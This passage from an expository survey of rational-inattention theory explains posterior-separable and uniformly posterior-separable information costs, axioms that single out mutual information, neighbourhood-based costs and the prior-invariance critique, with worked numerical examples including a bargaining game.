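Let the prior be 1/2 and consider four experiments. The first leads to the beliefs 1/4 and 3/4 with equal probability. The second reveals the state, so it leads to 0 or 1. The third leads to 1/4 with probability 2/3 and to 1 with probability 1/3. The fourth mirrors it, with probability 2/3 on 3/4 and 1/3 on 0. Now run the first experiment with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. The beliefs 1/4 and 3/4 each occur with probability 1/3, and 0 and 1 with probability 1/6. Tossing a fair coin between the third and fourth experiments gives exactly the same distribution. Linearity therefore forces

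⅔c₁ + ⅓c₂ = ½c₃ + ½c₄.

The cost can depend on how often each belief occurs but not on which beliefs occur together. Mathematically, a function that is linear under mixing on this set extends to a linear function of the probabilities μ(p), and such a function is a sum of probabilities times coefficients:

c(μ) = Σ μ(p) ψ(p).

Here ψ(p) is the cost assigned to posterior belief p, and ψ is zero at the prior because learning nothing has no cost. Blackwell monotonicity makes ψ convex. If further evidence splits the belief p into two beliefs with mean p, the experiment has become more informative, so the average of ψ over the two can't be below ψ(p). A cost of this form is posterior-separable. The function ψ may be entirely different at another prior, since linearity applies only to distributions with the same mean.

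Sims's model of fixed capacity violates linearity because its cost is zero for any information within the capacity and infinite for anything beyond it. With a capacity of 0.328 nats, a person cannot learn the state for certain, which takes 0.693 nats, but can learn it with probability 0.4 at zero cost, because that takes only 0.277 nats. Linearity would make learning it with probability 0.4 infinitely costly too. More generally, linearity fails whenever attention becomes harder the more of it a person has already used, as with fatigue.

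Cheng and Kim's additive costs are posterior-separable at every prior that gives each state positive probability. A signal with list v occurs with probability Q = Σ π(θ)v(θ), and Bayes' rule gives v(θ) = Q p(θ)/π(θ). The signal contributes g(v) to the cost, which equals Q g(p/π) because g is sublinear. So the price of belief p is g(p/π), where the division is state by state. Conversely, any cost on experiments that is posterior-separable at every such prior must be additive and sublinear, and must be zero for uninformative experiments. If g(v) = |v₁ − v₂|, the running experiment costs |0.9 − 0.5| + |0.1 − 0.5| = 0.8 whatever the prior, but the price of a given belief changes with the prior.

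Posterior-separable costs now dominate the field, according to Bloedel and colleagues. Most applications also assume the same function for every prior.

### One step or two

One more assumption gives the uniformly posterior-separable (UPS) costs. A person can often learn in stages, for example by skimming a report and then reading it properly. Suppose that reaching a given posterior distribution costs the same in one step as in two, where the cost of two steps is the cost of the first plus the expected cost of the second. Zhong (2018) proves in a few lines in *The Indirect Cost of Information* that a bounded, monotone cost has this property exactly when it is UPS.

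Let R(p) be the cost of learning the state for certain, starting from belief p. Take any experiment, with posterior distribution μ at prior π. One way to learn the state is to run this experiment first and then, from whichever belief p results, to learn the rest. This costs c(μ) + Σ μ(p)R(p). Learning the state in one step costs R(π). By assumption the two are equal, so

c(μ) = R(π) − Σ μ(p)R(p).

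Setting φ = −R turns this into the UPS formula, the average of φ over the posteriors minus φ at the prior. Since costs are never negative, R is concave and φ is convex. An observer could in principle measure the potential φ, because at each belief it equals minus the cost of full revelation from that belief.

For mutual information, R is entropy, but other potentials are just as consistent. If R(p) is p(1 − p), the variance of an indicator for state 1, the running experiment costs 0.048 at prior 1/2 and 0.011 at prior 0.9. Liang describes all UPS costs as the expected reduction of some measure of uncertainty. Only compression invariance singles out entropy among these measures.

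Indifference between learning in one step and learning in two rules out some posterior-separable costs. Suppose the cost of an experiment is the share of prior entropy that it removes. At any one prior this is mutual information times a constant, so it is posterior-separable. But full revelation costs 1 from every uncertain belief, so for a person with prior 1/2, the running experiment followed by full revelation costs 1.147, while full revelation in one step costs 1. With other cost functions, splitting lowers the total cost. A person who can choose freely between large and small steps will choose the steps with the lowest total cost, and Bloedel and Zhong derive UPS costs from this minimisation instead of assuming indifference.

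Zhong's proof also needs full revelation to have a finite cost. It does not cover costs under which certainty is infinitely expensive.

### The highest chord

UPS costs owe much of their popularity to a geometric method for solving problems with them. Let v(p) be the best expected payoff at belief p. The decision maker chooses posteriors that average to the prior, to maximise

Σ μ(p)[v(p) − φ(p)] + φ(π).

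The last term is fixed, so only the average of the net utility v(p) − φ(p) matters. With two states, we can plot net utility against the probability of state 1. If there are two posteriors, their average net utility is the height, at the prior, of the chord joining their points on the curve. The best pair lies at the ends of the chord that is highest at the prior. Repeating this for every prior gives the smallest concave function that lies on or above the curve, so economists call the method concavification. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed it for repeated games, and it also solves problems of Bayesian persuasion, in which a sender decides what evidence a receiver will see.

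In the matching problem with a reward of 1 and λ = 0.5, net utility is max(p, 1 − p) + 0.5H(p). Its graph has two equal peaks of 1.063, at p = 0.119 and p = 0.881, and dips to 0.847 between them at p = 1/2. The highest chord joins the peaks. Subtracting 0.5H(1/2) = 0.347 from the chord's height gives 0.717, the payoff that the logit rule produced.

With more states, the chord becomes a plane or hyperplane. Caplin and colleagues prove that a strategy is optimal exactly when some hyperplane touches the net utility of each chosen action at its posterior and no action's net utility rises above the hyperplane at any belief. The slopes of the hyperplane are Lagrange multipliers. The method also works for posterior-separable costs, but the curve has to be redrawn for each prior.

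Under a UPS cost the curve does not move when the prior changes. At a prior of 0.7 the highest chord still runs from 0.119 to 0.881, and we only read its height at a different point. The person therefore ends up with the same two beliefs, and reaches 0.881 with probability (0.7 − 0.119)/(0.881 − 0.119) = 0.763, the weight on guessing state 1 in the logit solution. A prior of 0.9 lies beyond the end of the chord, so the person learns nothing. Beliefs that are optimal at one prior remain optimal at any other prior that is an average of them, a property called locally invariant posteriors.

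A cost that is posterior-separable but not uniformly so can break the pattern. Suppose the cost is 0.347 times the share of entropy removed, which agrees with the example at a prior of 1/2. At a prior of 0.7 there is less entropy to remove, so each nat costs more, and the person stops at a confidence of 0.854 instead of 0.881. Dean and Neligh test for UPS costs, which they call "posterior separable", by checking whether posteriors are locally invariant, and their evidence is mixed.

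Denti (2022), in *Posterior Separable Cost of Information*, finds that separability suits some experimental situations and not others. In an online appendix, Denti considers a subject who judges whether a screen shows more red dots, and who at one prior chooses to become certain. Because the curve is fixed, the highest chord then runs from 0 to 1 at every prior, so the subject must also become certain when the prior is 0.999 and the stakes are a little higher. Denti thinks this is counterintuitive, since someone so sure in advance might not bother to look at all.

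The variance potential shows how this happens. If full revelation costs 0.8p(1 − p) and the reward is 1, then at a prior of 1/2 certainty is worth 0.5 and costs 0.2. At a prior of 0.99 it is worth only 0.01, but its cost also falls, to 0.0079. Entropy avoids the extreme result because the marginal cost of complete certainty is infinite.

### Separability as a pattern in choices

Linearity and indifference between learning in one step and in two are axioms about costs, which nobody observes directly. Three papers have looked for equivalent conditions on behaviour, and they differ mainly in how much behaviour they assume an economist can observe.

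Caplin and colleagues (2022) assume the most. Their observer knows the payoffs and the prior, and sees how often the person takes each action in each state, for every prior and every finite menu. Three axioms, called No Improving Action Switches, No Improving Attention Cycles and Completeness, then determine the cost. A further axiom makes the contribution of each posterior independent of the others that occur with it, which gives a posterior-separable cost. Another gives the UPS class. They also assume that the convex function is strictly convex.

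Denti works with a finite data set, as an experimenter would have. The main condition is a stronger form of the "no improving attention cycles" condition. It considers exchanges of single posteriors between problems, whereas the original condition exchanges everything the person learned in one problem for everything learned in another. The posteriors in each problem must still average to the same prior, and each posterior must occur as often as before across all the problems together. Such an exchange leaves the total of any posterior-separable cost unchanged, so if it raises the total payoff, no posterior-separable cost explains the data.

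Some behaviour passes the weaker test and fails the stronger one. Suppose the prior is 1/2. When the reward is 1, the person's posterior is 0.3 or 0.7 with equal probability, and they are right 70 per cent of the time. When the reward is 2, the posterior is 0.35 with probability 0.75 or 0.95 with probability 0.25, and they are right 72.5 per cent of the time. Accuracy rises with the reward, and the total payoff of 0.7 + 1.45 = 2.15 is higher than the 2.125 from a complete swap of the two posterior distributions.

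Moving some beliefs between the two problems raises the total payoff. Probability of 0.4 at belief 0.35 moves from the high-stakes problem to the low-stakes one, while 0.35 at belief 0.3 and 0.05 at belief 0.7, which also average to 0.35, move the other way. Accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.68 in the low-stakes problem and rises from 0.725 to 0.745 in the high-stakes one, so the total payoff rises to 0.68 + 1.49 = 2.17. Each belief is as common as before across the two problems, so a posterior-separable cost function gives the same total cost and cannot explain this person's original choices, though a general cost function can.

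If all the data come from one prior, no test can distinguish a uniformly posterior-separable (UPS) cost from one that is only posterior-separable. With several priors, UPS costs explain a data set exactly when actions are optimal at their revealed posteriors and no exchange of posteriors across menus and priors raises the total payoff. Denti shows that one linear programme covers all possible exchanges, and that a variant of it measures how severe a violation is.

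De Oliveira and Mensch start from the preferences over menus that a person has before learning anything. They assume that these preferences come from some cost that satisfies the three weak axioms and a technical continuity condition, and then add two axioms.

The first is Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives. If menus F and G are each worth no more than the options they have in common, then the combined menu is worth no more either. The second is Ignorance Equivalence. Every menu has a single option that is worth the same as the menu and does not raise the menu's value when included in it. This option may pay different amounts in different states. In the matching problem at a prior of 0.7, it pays 0.885 in state 1 and 0.461 in state 2. For mutual information, these payoffs are the m(θ) from the derivation of the logit rule.

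Fixed capacity violates the second axiom. At a prior of 1/2 and a capacity of 0.328 nats, the matching menu is worth 0.881. Adding any option worth 0.881 at the prior raises the menu's value. The person can use the whole capacity to learn the state for certain with probability 0.473 and take the new option otherwise, which is worth 0.473 + 0.527 × 0.881 = 0.937.

De Oliveira and Mensch prove that the two axioms hold exactly when the cost is posterior-separable and satisfies a mild smoothness condition. With two states, the condition is that ψ has no kink at the prior. Their counterexample is ψ(p) = |p − ½| + (p − ½)², which has a kink at the prior of ½. Bet a pays 19/16 in state 1 and loses 21/16 in state 2, and bet b does the reverse. If the person can only take bet a or do nothing, learning is not worth its cost, and the same is true for bet b. If both bets are available, the person can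 learn the state at a cost of ¾ and always win 19/16, for a profit of 7/16.

With the kink, learning even a little has a substantial cost, whereas with a smooth function it costs almost nothing. Some people may find it an effort to start paying attention, so the first axiom excludes some plausible behaviour as well as some awkward mathematics. The usual costs, including entropy and variance, have no kink. If one set of convex functions generates the cost at every prior and the person satisfies both axioms at every prior, the cost is UPS and its potential is differentiable.

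## The axiom that singles out mutual information, 2017 to 2022

The axioms behind UPS costs do not determine the potential. In a 2017 working paper, published in 2022, Caplin and colleagues added an axiom about states that differ in ways that don't matter to the decision. Mutual information is the only UPS cost that satisfies it.

### Choices that ignore irrelevant distinctions

Bloedel and Zhong use the example of a political candidate whose platform may be left-leaning (l), centrist (c) or right-leaning (r). Suppose a voter gets a payoff of 1 for saying correctly whether the candidate is right-leaning, and 0 otherwise. Each answer then has the same payoff in l as in c. Caplin and colleagues call a decision problem basic if no two possible states have the same payoffs for every action. The voter's problem isn't basic, but it becomes basic if all the prior probability of l and c moves to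 one of them.

Their axiom, Invariance Under Compression, requires a person to behave in the original problem exactly as in each of its basic versions. The voter must therefore answer "right" as often in state l as in state c. Moving prior probability between l and c must also leave the frequency of each answer in each state unchanged.

The logit rule meets both requirements. With λ = 0.5 and a prior of 1/3 on r, the voter answers "right" 74 per cent of the time in state r and 5 per cent in each of the other states. These percentages are the same whether l and c have prior probabilities of 1/3 each, or 0.6 and 1/15.

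A UPS cost with another potential can break both. One example is the sum of squared beliefs, φ(p) = Σ p(θ)². If the three states are equally likely, the voter answers "right" 62.5 per cent of the time in state r and 6.25 per cent of the time in both l and c. If the prior on l, c and r is (5/12, 1/4, 1/3), the voter still answers "right" 62.5 per cent of the time in r, but 10 per cent of the time in l and never in c. The voter is now learning something about whether the state is l or c, which is of no use. With this potential, the belief in l and the belief in c must each differ by 1/3 between the two answers, whatever the prior. Under the second prior, c is less likely than l, and this difference is enough to rule it out after the answer "right".

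The theorem is that data generated by a UPS cost satisfy Invariance Under Compression if and only if the cost is mutual information. A single choice made with some attention then determines λ, the multiplier on mutual information, and λ determines behaviour in every other problem.

Showing that mutual information satisfies the axiom is fairly easy, but proving the converse takes a long appendix. Caplin and colleagues first show that relabelling the states does not change the potential. With four or more states, they then show that moving a little probability from state j to state i changes the potential at the rate f(p(i)) − f(p(j)), for some function f of one probability. They use the axiom again to show that p f′(p) is constant, so f is a logarithm and the potential is minus the entropy, up to a multiple. Finally, they merge states to extend the result to problems with two or three states.

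### Two axioms on the cost

Bloedel and Zhong moved the idea from choices to costs, where it divides into two separate axioms.

Weak compression invariance requires that if an experiment does not distinguish between certain states, moving prior probability among them does not change its cost. Suppose the voter learns only whether the candidate is right-leaning. At equal priors, the entropy is 1.099 nats before the experiment. With probability 2/3 the voter learns that the candidate is l or c, which leaves an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is 1.099 − (2/3) × 0.693 = 0.637. At the prior (0.6, 1/15, 1/3), the entropy is 0.853 before the experiment and 0.325 if the candidate is not right-leaning, so the mutual information is also 0.853 − (2/3) × 0.325 = 0.637. The sum of squares gives different costs at the two priors.

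| Prior on l, c and r | Mutual information | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.637 | 0.333 |
| 0.6, 1/15, 1/3 | 0.637 | 0.404 |
| 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 0.637 | 0.444 |

Compression monotonicity keeps the prior fixed and replaces the signal probabilities of any experiment in l and c with their average, weighted by the prior. The result is just as informative about whether the candidate is right-leaning but no longer distinguishes l from c. The axiom requires the new experiment to cost no more than the original.

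Suppose the prior over states l, c and r is (0.6, 0.15, 0.25), and a signal s appears with probability 7/12 in state l, always in state c and never in state r. The average probability of s across l and c, weighted by the prior, is 2/3. Replacing both probabilities with this average lowers mutual information from 0.286 to 0.216 nats but raises the sum-of-squares cost from 0.095 to 0.105. Under the sum-of-squares cost, someone who only wants to know about r would therefore face a lower cost by also getting evidence that distinguishes l from c.

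Blackwell monotonicity does not rule this out, because neither experiment is a noisy version of the other. The original can lead to the belief (0.5, 0, 0.5), which excludes the centre, but the averaged one cannot. The averaged experiment can leave the voter 80 per cent sure of l, but the original allows at most 70 per cent.

Bloedel and Zhong prove that if a UPS cost is bounded (some finite number exceeds the cost of every experiment) and there are at least three states, then either axiom alone forces the cost to be mutual information. The behavioural axiom of Caplin and colleagues combines the two axioms. Tian had already proved the result for compression monotonicity in 2019, under the name "distraction free" and with very similar methods. With only two states, neither axiom restricts a Blackwell-monotone cost, because merging the two states leaves nothing to learn.

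### From merging states to entropy

The proof goes through Shannon's requirement that splitting a choice into two stages leave total uncertainty unchanged. If l, c and r have probabilities a, b and r, and the first stage settles only whether the state is r, the requirement is

H(a, b, r) = H(a + b, r) + (a + b) H(a/(a + b), b/(a + b)).

For any bounded UPS cost, let R(p) be the cost of learning the state for certain starting from belief p, so R is zero at certainty. Since the cost is bounded, R extends continuously to beliefs that rule out a state. Learning only whether the state is r costs R(a, b, r) minus (a + b) R(a/(a + b), b/(a + b), 0). If all the probability of l and c moves to l, the same experiment reveals the state and costs R(a + b, 0, r). Weak compression invariance requires these two costs to be equal, which gives the equation above with R in place of H.

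Compression monotonicity leads to the same equation by a less direct route. Suppose an experiment produces two beliefs. One is (x, 1 − x, 0), and the other gives l and c a total probability of m, split in the same proportions. Shifting a little probability from l to c in one belief, and back in the other, keeps the average belief at the prior and teaches the person something about l and c. By the axiom this can't lower the cost, so at equal proportions the shift must have no first-order effect. This means that

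d/dx R(mx, m(1 − x), 1 − m) = m · d/dx R(x, 1 − x, 0).

Integrating from x to 1 recovers the equation. For the sum of squares, the two sides agree only when x = 1/2 or m = 1, which is why the example above needed unequal priors on l and c.

The equation also implies that R is symmetric across states. Applying it to a state with positive probability and a state with zero probability shows that moving all the probability from the first to the second leaves R unchanged. Repeating this move takes (x, 1 − x, 0) to (0, 1 − x, x), then to (1 − x, 0, x), and finally to (1 − x, x, 0), so swapping the probabilities of l and c does not change R.

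With two possible states, R is therefore a function f of one probability, with f(x) = f(1 − x). With three, we can merge l with c first, or c with r first, and both must give the same total:

f(r) + (1 − r) f(a/(1 − r)) = f(a) + (1 − a) f(r/(1 − a)).

If f is smooth, we can differentiate both sides once in a and once in r. Writing x for a/(1 − r) and y for r/(1 − a), and multiplying by b, we get

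x(1 − x) f″(x) = y(1 − y) f″(y).

Since x and y can take any values between 0 and 1 independently, both sides are constant. So f″(x) is a negative constant divided by x(1 − x). Integrating twice, with f equal to zero at both ends, gives a multiple of the entropy −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x). Dmitrii Faddeev proved in 1956 that f need only be continuous, and Bloedel and Zhong rely on this result.

Once the cost is UPS, Shannon's equation follows from invariance in a few lines, and Bloedel and Zhong say their theorem implies the behavioural one. Caplin and colleagues had thought the resemblance between their axiom and the equation superficial, and had found it hard to see how axioms on costs could lead to a theorem about choices.

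### Invariant costs other than mutual information

The theorem needs the cost to be bounded. Bloedel and Zhong give an unbounded counterexample, a symmetric form of the total information cost. For an experiment that does not distinguish l from c, it equals

(π(l) + π(c)) D(P‖P_r) + 2π(r) D(P_r‖P),

where P is the distribution of signals in l and c, and P_r is the distribution in r. Only the sum of the priors on l and c appears, so weak compression invariance holds. Compression monotonicity fails. The factor 2 is the number of states other than r, so if the modeller split l into two states the cost would rise. Moving probability among a fixed list of states is thus a weaker test than changing the list.

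The theorem also requires the potential to be the same at every prior. A posterior-separable cost whose potential varies with the prior can still be compression-invariant and compression monotone. One example is the average distance between posterior and prior, measured as half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Learning whether the candidate is right-leaning then costs 4/9 at every prior in the table. Both properties also hold for any cost that takes a convex function of the ratio p(θ)/π(θ) in each state and averages it with the prior as weights. An experiment that doesn't distinguish l from c leaves their ratios equal, so merging the two states doesn't change the cost.

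Csaba goes further and gives up posterior separability too. The starting point is the description of mutual information as an average KL divergence from the closest single distribution over signals. Replacing KL divergence with a family of divergences due to Alfréd Rényi, which has a parameter α, gives α-mutual information:

I_α = [α/(α − 1)] ln Σ_s (Σ_θ π(θ) P(s|θ)^α)^(1/α).

As α approaches 1, the cost becomes mutual information. The prior enters only through the inner sum, where the prior probabilities of states with the same signal probabilities are added together, so the cost does not depend on how the prior divides probability between l and c. Learning whether the candidate is right-leaning costs 0.588 at every prior in the table when α = 1/2, and 0.664 when α = 2. Csaba proves that every member of the family is invariant and that the resulting choices satisfy Invariance Under Compression.

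The cost isn't posterior-separable. Suppose the experiment works only half the time and otherwise produces a blank signal. A posterior-separable cost would fall by half. When α = 1/2, the cost falls from 0.588 to 0.251, which is less than half. When α = 2, it falls from 0.664 to 0.360, which is more than half and violates the convexity axiom. Other values of α above 1 also conflict with that axiom, but values below 1 do not.

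Csaba also points out that an increasing transformation of α-mutual information is posterior-separable. Someone minimizing the information cost of reaching a given expected payoff would make the same choices with or without the transformation. But the transformed cost is not UPS, because its convex function depends on the prior.

Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2025), in *Modeling information acquisition via f-divergence and duality*, study another family of costs, Csiszár information, which overlaps with the posterior-separable class only at mutual information. These costs also sum a convex function over states with the prior as weights, so merging states that the signal does not distinguish again leaves the cost unchanged. Many costs besides mutual information therefore satisfy invariance. The theorem gives no reason to prefer mutual information to the others unless one accepts that the same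 potential should apply at every prior.

### Nearby states

Critics usually object to the axiom. In *Rational Inattention and Perceptual Distance*, Walker-Jones (2019) imagines a screen with 100 red and blue balls, of which 40, 49, 51 or 60 are red, with equal probability. Accepting a prize pays y if most balls are blue and −y if most are red, and refusing it pays nothing. Since 40 and 49 have the same payoffs, the axiom requires the person to accept equally often at both. If the cost is mutual information, with y = 1 and λ = 0.5, they accept 88.1 per cent of the time when there are 40 or 49 red balls, and 11.9 per cent of the time when there are 51 or 60. Intuitively, 40 should be much easier to tell from 60 than 49 is from 51, and experiments with such screens support this.

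Walker-Jones traces the prediction to Shannon's equation, which splits the uncertainty into uncertainty about which colour is in the majority and uncertainty about the exact number given the majority. A person whose behaviour differed between 40 and 49 would be learning something about the exact number, which adds to the information cost but brings no benefit.

Bloedel and Zhong defend the axiom for information that is already available and only needs processing. They argue that people can learn to encode such material efficiently, and that without the axiom two news outlets that report the same facts in different language could differ in cost. A reader might then choose the less informative outlet because it is easier to read, which they regard as inconsistent with standard Bayesian rationality. That judgment seems harsh for readers who find reading tiring. Bloedel and Zhong accept that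 the distance between states naturally affects the cost of producing new information.

The axiom may fail even when people only process information and don't have to produce it. Hébert and Woodford (2020), in *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, cite a classic experiment in which people judge quickly whether a two-digit number is larger than a reference number such as 65. They are slower and make more mistakes when the number is close to 65, although the digits are legible. The brain seems to represent even written numbers as approximate sizes, so similarity can matter for material that people only have to read.

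### Neighbourhoods

Hébert and Woodford keep the UPS form and replace invariance with assumptions about similarity. The modeller specifies neighbourhoods, which are overlapping sets of states that are hard to tell apart. If two states share a neighbourhood, telling the pair from all other states must cost less than telling each of the two from every other state, because it doesn't require telling the two apart. If they share no neighbourhood, the two costs must be equal. They also assume that replacing a state that belongs to several neighbourhoods with copies, one in each neighbourhood, does not change the cost.

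These assumptions make the potential a sum of separate terms, one for each neighbourhood, weighted by the probability that the state lies there. If states that belong to exactly the same neighbourhoods can also merge freely, each term must be Shannon's. The uncertainty measure is then

R(p) = Σ c_i p(N_i) H(p given N_i),

where N_i is a neighbourhood, c_i is a constant for the difficulty of telling its members apart, and the last factor is the entropy of the belief within the neighbourhood. If one neighbourhood contains every state, this is ordinary mutual information.

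For the candidate, we can put l and c in one neighbourhood and c and r in another, with both constants equal to 1. At equal priors, learning whether the candidate is left-leaning costs 0.462, as does learning whether the candidate is right-leaning. Learning whether the candidate is a centrist costs 0.924, the sum of the two, because c shares a neighbourhood with l and another with r, while l and r share none. Under mutual information, all three cost 0.637.

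The cost of learning whether the candidate is right-leaning now depends on how the prior divides probability between l and c, which violates weak compression invariance. At the prior (0.6, 1/15, 1/3), the cost falls from 0.462 to 0.180 because the likely alternative to r is l, which is easy to tell from r. If the priors on l and c are swapped, the cost is 0.608 because the likely alternative is c, which is next to r and harder to tell from it.

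The same construction changes the prediction for the screen of balls. Suppose that 40 and 49 red balls form one neighbourhood, 49 and 51 another, and 51 and 60 a third, each with a constant of 1. With y = 1, the person accepts the prize 96 per cent of the time when there are 40 red balls, 82 per cent at 49, 18 per cent at 51 and 4 per cent at 60. The frequency therefore varies within each majority, even though the payoff depends only on which colour is in the majority.

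If the states lie on a line, the cost approaches an average of the Fisher information as the modeller refines the grid. Fisher information measures how quickly the signal probabilities change with the state. In the limit, a signal whose probabilities jump at a threshold has infinite cost, so response curves have to be smooth.

Other generalisations also relax the symmetry. Walker-Jones starts from five axioms about the cost of questions whose answers depend only on the state, and derives a cost that combines several entropies. With this cost, an investor can find a local business easier to learn about than a foreign one with the same prospects, whereas under mutual information the two must cost the same. Bloedel and colleagues propose nested Shannon entropy, in which a person first learns which group of similar states contains the true one and then learns about the states within that group.

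This flexibility requires the modeller to supply the neighbourhoods and their constants, whereas mutual information requires only λ. Hébert and Woodford treat the neighbourhoods and constants as part of the environment, like the payoffs, because the same decision can be easier on one screen than on another.

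## The objection that a cost should not depend on the prior, 2012 to 2023

Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhood-based cost addresses the complaint that mutual information treats all pairs of states alike, but not the complaint about near-certain priors. It is a weighted sum of entropies, so it still falls to zero as the decision maker becomes sure of the state. Several economists think this is wrong in principle whenever learning means running an experiment in the ordinary sense.

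### The price of a drug trial

A drug trial needs the same patients, doctors and doses whether the company expects the drug to work or has no idea. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) use this case in *Costly Persuasion* to explain how they measure the cost of evidence. In their model, a sender designs an investigation to influence someone else's decision. They first consider basing the cost on the expected fall in uncertainty from the prior that both people hold. They reject this measure when the cost represents physical resources, because the same trial would become cheaper as the company grew more confident, as the running example does under mutual information.

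They add that even the ranking of two experiments by cost could depend on the prior. The running example and its mirror image, in which s has probability 0.5 in state 1 and 0.9 in state 2, both cost 0.102 at a prior of 1/2. At a prior of 0.9 on state 1, the original costs 0.043 and the mirror image 0.034. At a prior of 0.1 the two figures change places, whereas a list of prices for physical tests would rank the experiments the same way at every prior.

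Bloedel and Zhong call this argument the "Prior-Invariance Critique" and find versions of it in work by Michael Woodford (2012) and several later authors. The critique applies to every bounded UPS cost, not only mutual information, because all of them depend on the prior.

### Why no bounded UPS cost is prior-invariant

Let φ be the potential, finite and continuous everywhere, including at beliefs that are certain of a state. Write δ₁ for certainty of state 1. At prior π, learning the state for certain costs

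R(π) = Σ π(θ) φ(δ_θ) − φ(π).

Full revelation is at least as informative as any other experiment, and UPS costs are Blackwell monotone, so no experiment costs more than full revelation, which costs R(π). As π approaches δ₁, the sum Σ_θ π(θ)φ(δ_θ) approaches φ(δ₁), and so does φ(π), because φ is continuous. R(π) therefore goes to zero, and so does the cost of every experiment.

If an experiment has the same cost at every prior that gives each state positive probability, that cost must be zero, because it is at most R(π), which approaches zero as π approaches certainty. The only prior-invariant bounded UPS cost is therefore the one that assigns zero cost to every experiment.

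The proof needs a potential that is finite at certainty and the same for all priors. If learning the state for certain has an infinite cost, R(π) is infinite at every uncertain prior and gives no bound. The proof does not apply to the additive cost |v₁ − v₂|, which is bounded but only posterior-separable, so its potential varies with the prior.

### Posterior distributions that share an experiment

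Denti and colleagues turned the objection into a general test. The test requires comparing posterior distributions with different means. The usual ranking by spread cannot do this, so they define an experimental order. One posterior distribution is above another in this order if every experiment that generates the first is Blackwell above some experiment that generates the second.

When both priors give every state positive probability, the order reproduces the Blackwell order of the underlying experiments. The running experiment at a prior of 0.99 therefore ranks above its garbled version, with signal probabilities 0.95 and 0.75, at a prior of 1/2. A cost on posterior distributions that never falls with more information comes from a cost on experiments exactly when it respects this order. Mutual information violates the order because it assigns 0.005 to the original experiment at the prior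 of 0.99 and 0.042 to the garbled one at the prior of 1/2.

The test can also be done mechanically, by choosing a reference prior, say 1/2, and translating each posterior into the belief that the same signal would have produced from there. At a prior of 0.9, the posterior 0.942 has odds of 16.2 to 1. Dividing by the prior odds of 9 leaves 1.8 to 1, or 0.643, which is the posterior after s at a prior of 1/2. The other posterior at a prior of 0.9 is also 0.643, and it translates into 0.167. A cost that comes from experiments must assign the same number to both distributions of posteriors, but mutual information assigns 0.043 at a prior of 0.9 and 0.102 at a prior of 1/2.

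The test so far assumes that the decision maker runs one experiment, so it is too strict for someone who can run several in succession. But Denti and colleagues prove in their online appendix that mutual information cannot arise as the expected cost of a sequence of experiments that each have a fixed cost. The idea of the proof is short when there are two states.

Suppose the cost of full revelation goes to zero as the prior approaches certainty of state 1, and that this cost is the lowest expected total cost of a sequence of experiments that reveals the state, where each experiment has its own cost. Since a prior close to state 1 puts nearly all its weight on that state, there must be a sequence that reveals the state with certainty and has a very low average cost when state 1 is true, say 0.0001. Now suppose a person with a prior of 1/2 runs this sequence but stops as soon as their belief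 in state 1 falls below 0.01.

By Bayes' rule, as long as the belief in state 1 is at least 0.01, the signals seen so far are at most 0.5/0.01 = 50 times as probable overall as they are in state 1. The person's expected cost is then at most 50 × 0.0001 = 0.005. When they stop, they either know the state or give state 1 a probability below 0.01. With a smaller threshold, and a sequence whose cost in state 1 is correspondingly low, both the expected cost and the remaining doubt shrink towards zero. Almost complete information would therefore cost almost nothing at a prior of 1/2, and by the same argument at every other prior. A bounded UPS cost is continuous, so complete information would have zero cost, and so would all other information.

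The result assumes little about the prices. With two states, it holds even if the price of an experiment depends on those already run, so it allows for both fatigue and growing expertise. With more states, the proof repeats the procedure state by state and allows for expertise but not fatigue. The crucial assumption is that the price of a step doesn't depend on the person's current belief. Without it, any UPS cost can arise from a sequence of steps, since the steps can have that same UPS cost. Denti and colleagues regard this as circular, because it only moves the dependence that needed explaining from the whole process to each step.

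The published article calls the offending property "free at full information", a term that *Flexible Learning via Noise Reduction* (2025) adopts when it describes the difficulties of rational inattention in games. A cost that comes from experiments cannot have this property. It must also be concave in the prior, because the expected cost of any fixed plan of experiments is linear in the prior and the minimum of several linear functions is concave.

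Mutual information passes this test, but Sims's fixed capacity fails it. With a capacity of 0.05 nats, the experiment in the running example is free at priors of 0.9 and 0.99 and impossible at 1/2. A person with a prior of 0.9 might be about to receive a hint that will move them to 1/2 with probability 0.18 and to 0.99 otherwise. They can run the experiment for free before the hint, but if they wait, it will be impossible with probability 0.18.

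### Free monitoring in a bargaining game

In a game, the cost's dependence on the prior can decide the outcome, because in equilibrium a player may well be certain of what the opponent has done. Denti and colleagues illustrate this with a bargaining game that Doron Ravid published in 2020.

A seller offers a good worth 3 to the buyer, at a price of 2, 3 or 6. If the buyer accepts, the seller gets the price and the buyer gets 3 minus the price. Otherwise both get nothing. The price is set out in a complicated contract, so the buyer has to choose an experiment to learn about the price, at a cost of k per nat of mutual information.

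Suppose the buyer is sure that the price is 2. Every experiment then costs zero, including one that reveals the price exactly. The buyer can plan to read the whole contract for nothing, accept if the price is 2 and refuse if it is anything else. A seller who faces this plan earns 2 by asking for 2 and nothing by asking for more, so they ask for 2, which confirms the buyer's belief. (Refusing a price of 3 is rational if a buyer who finds an unexpected offer fears the worst and believes the price is 6.)

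The same reasoning supports an equilibrium at a price of 3. If the seller can name any price, it supports an equilibrium at every price up to 3, so the model allows any division of the gains from trade. A buyer who must make an effort to observe prices does at least as well as one who sees them without effort, and possibly much better. If the buyer saw every price without effort and the seller could name any price, the seller would ask for 3 and the buyer would accept.

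The formula for mutual information shows why the reading is free. The cost is an average over states, weighted by their prior probabilities, of how far the distribution of signals in each state departs from the overall distribution. Suppose the unexpected prices have total probability ε. When one of them occurs, a buyer who checks perfectly whether the price is the expected one incurs a cost of −ln ε, which grows without limit as ε shrinks. But this cost enters the average with weight ε, and ε times −ln ε goes to zero, so the check has no expected cost for a buyer who gives unexpected prices zero probability.

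Ravid's remedy was to keep only equilibria that survive small mistakes. This treats the seller as choosing every price with some tiny probability, and requires the buyer's plan to stay optimal as these probabilities go to zero. The buyer then follows the logit rule, so raising the price by a small amount d lowers the probability of a sale, b, by b(1 − b)d/k. A price of 3 is optimal for the seller only if the gain of b·d on sales that still happen equals the loss of 3b(1 − b)d/k on sales that don't, which gives 1 − b = k/3. With k = 1, the seller asks for 3 and the buyer accepts with probability 2/3.

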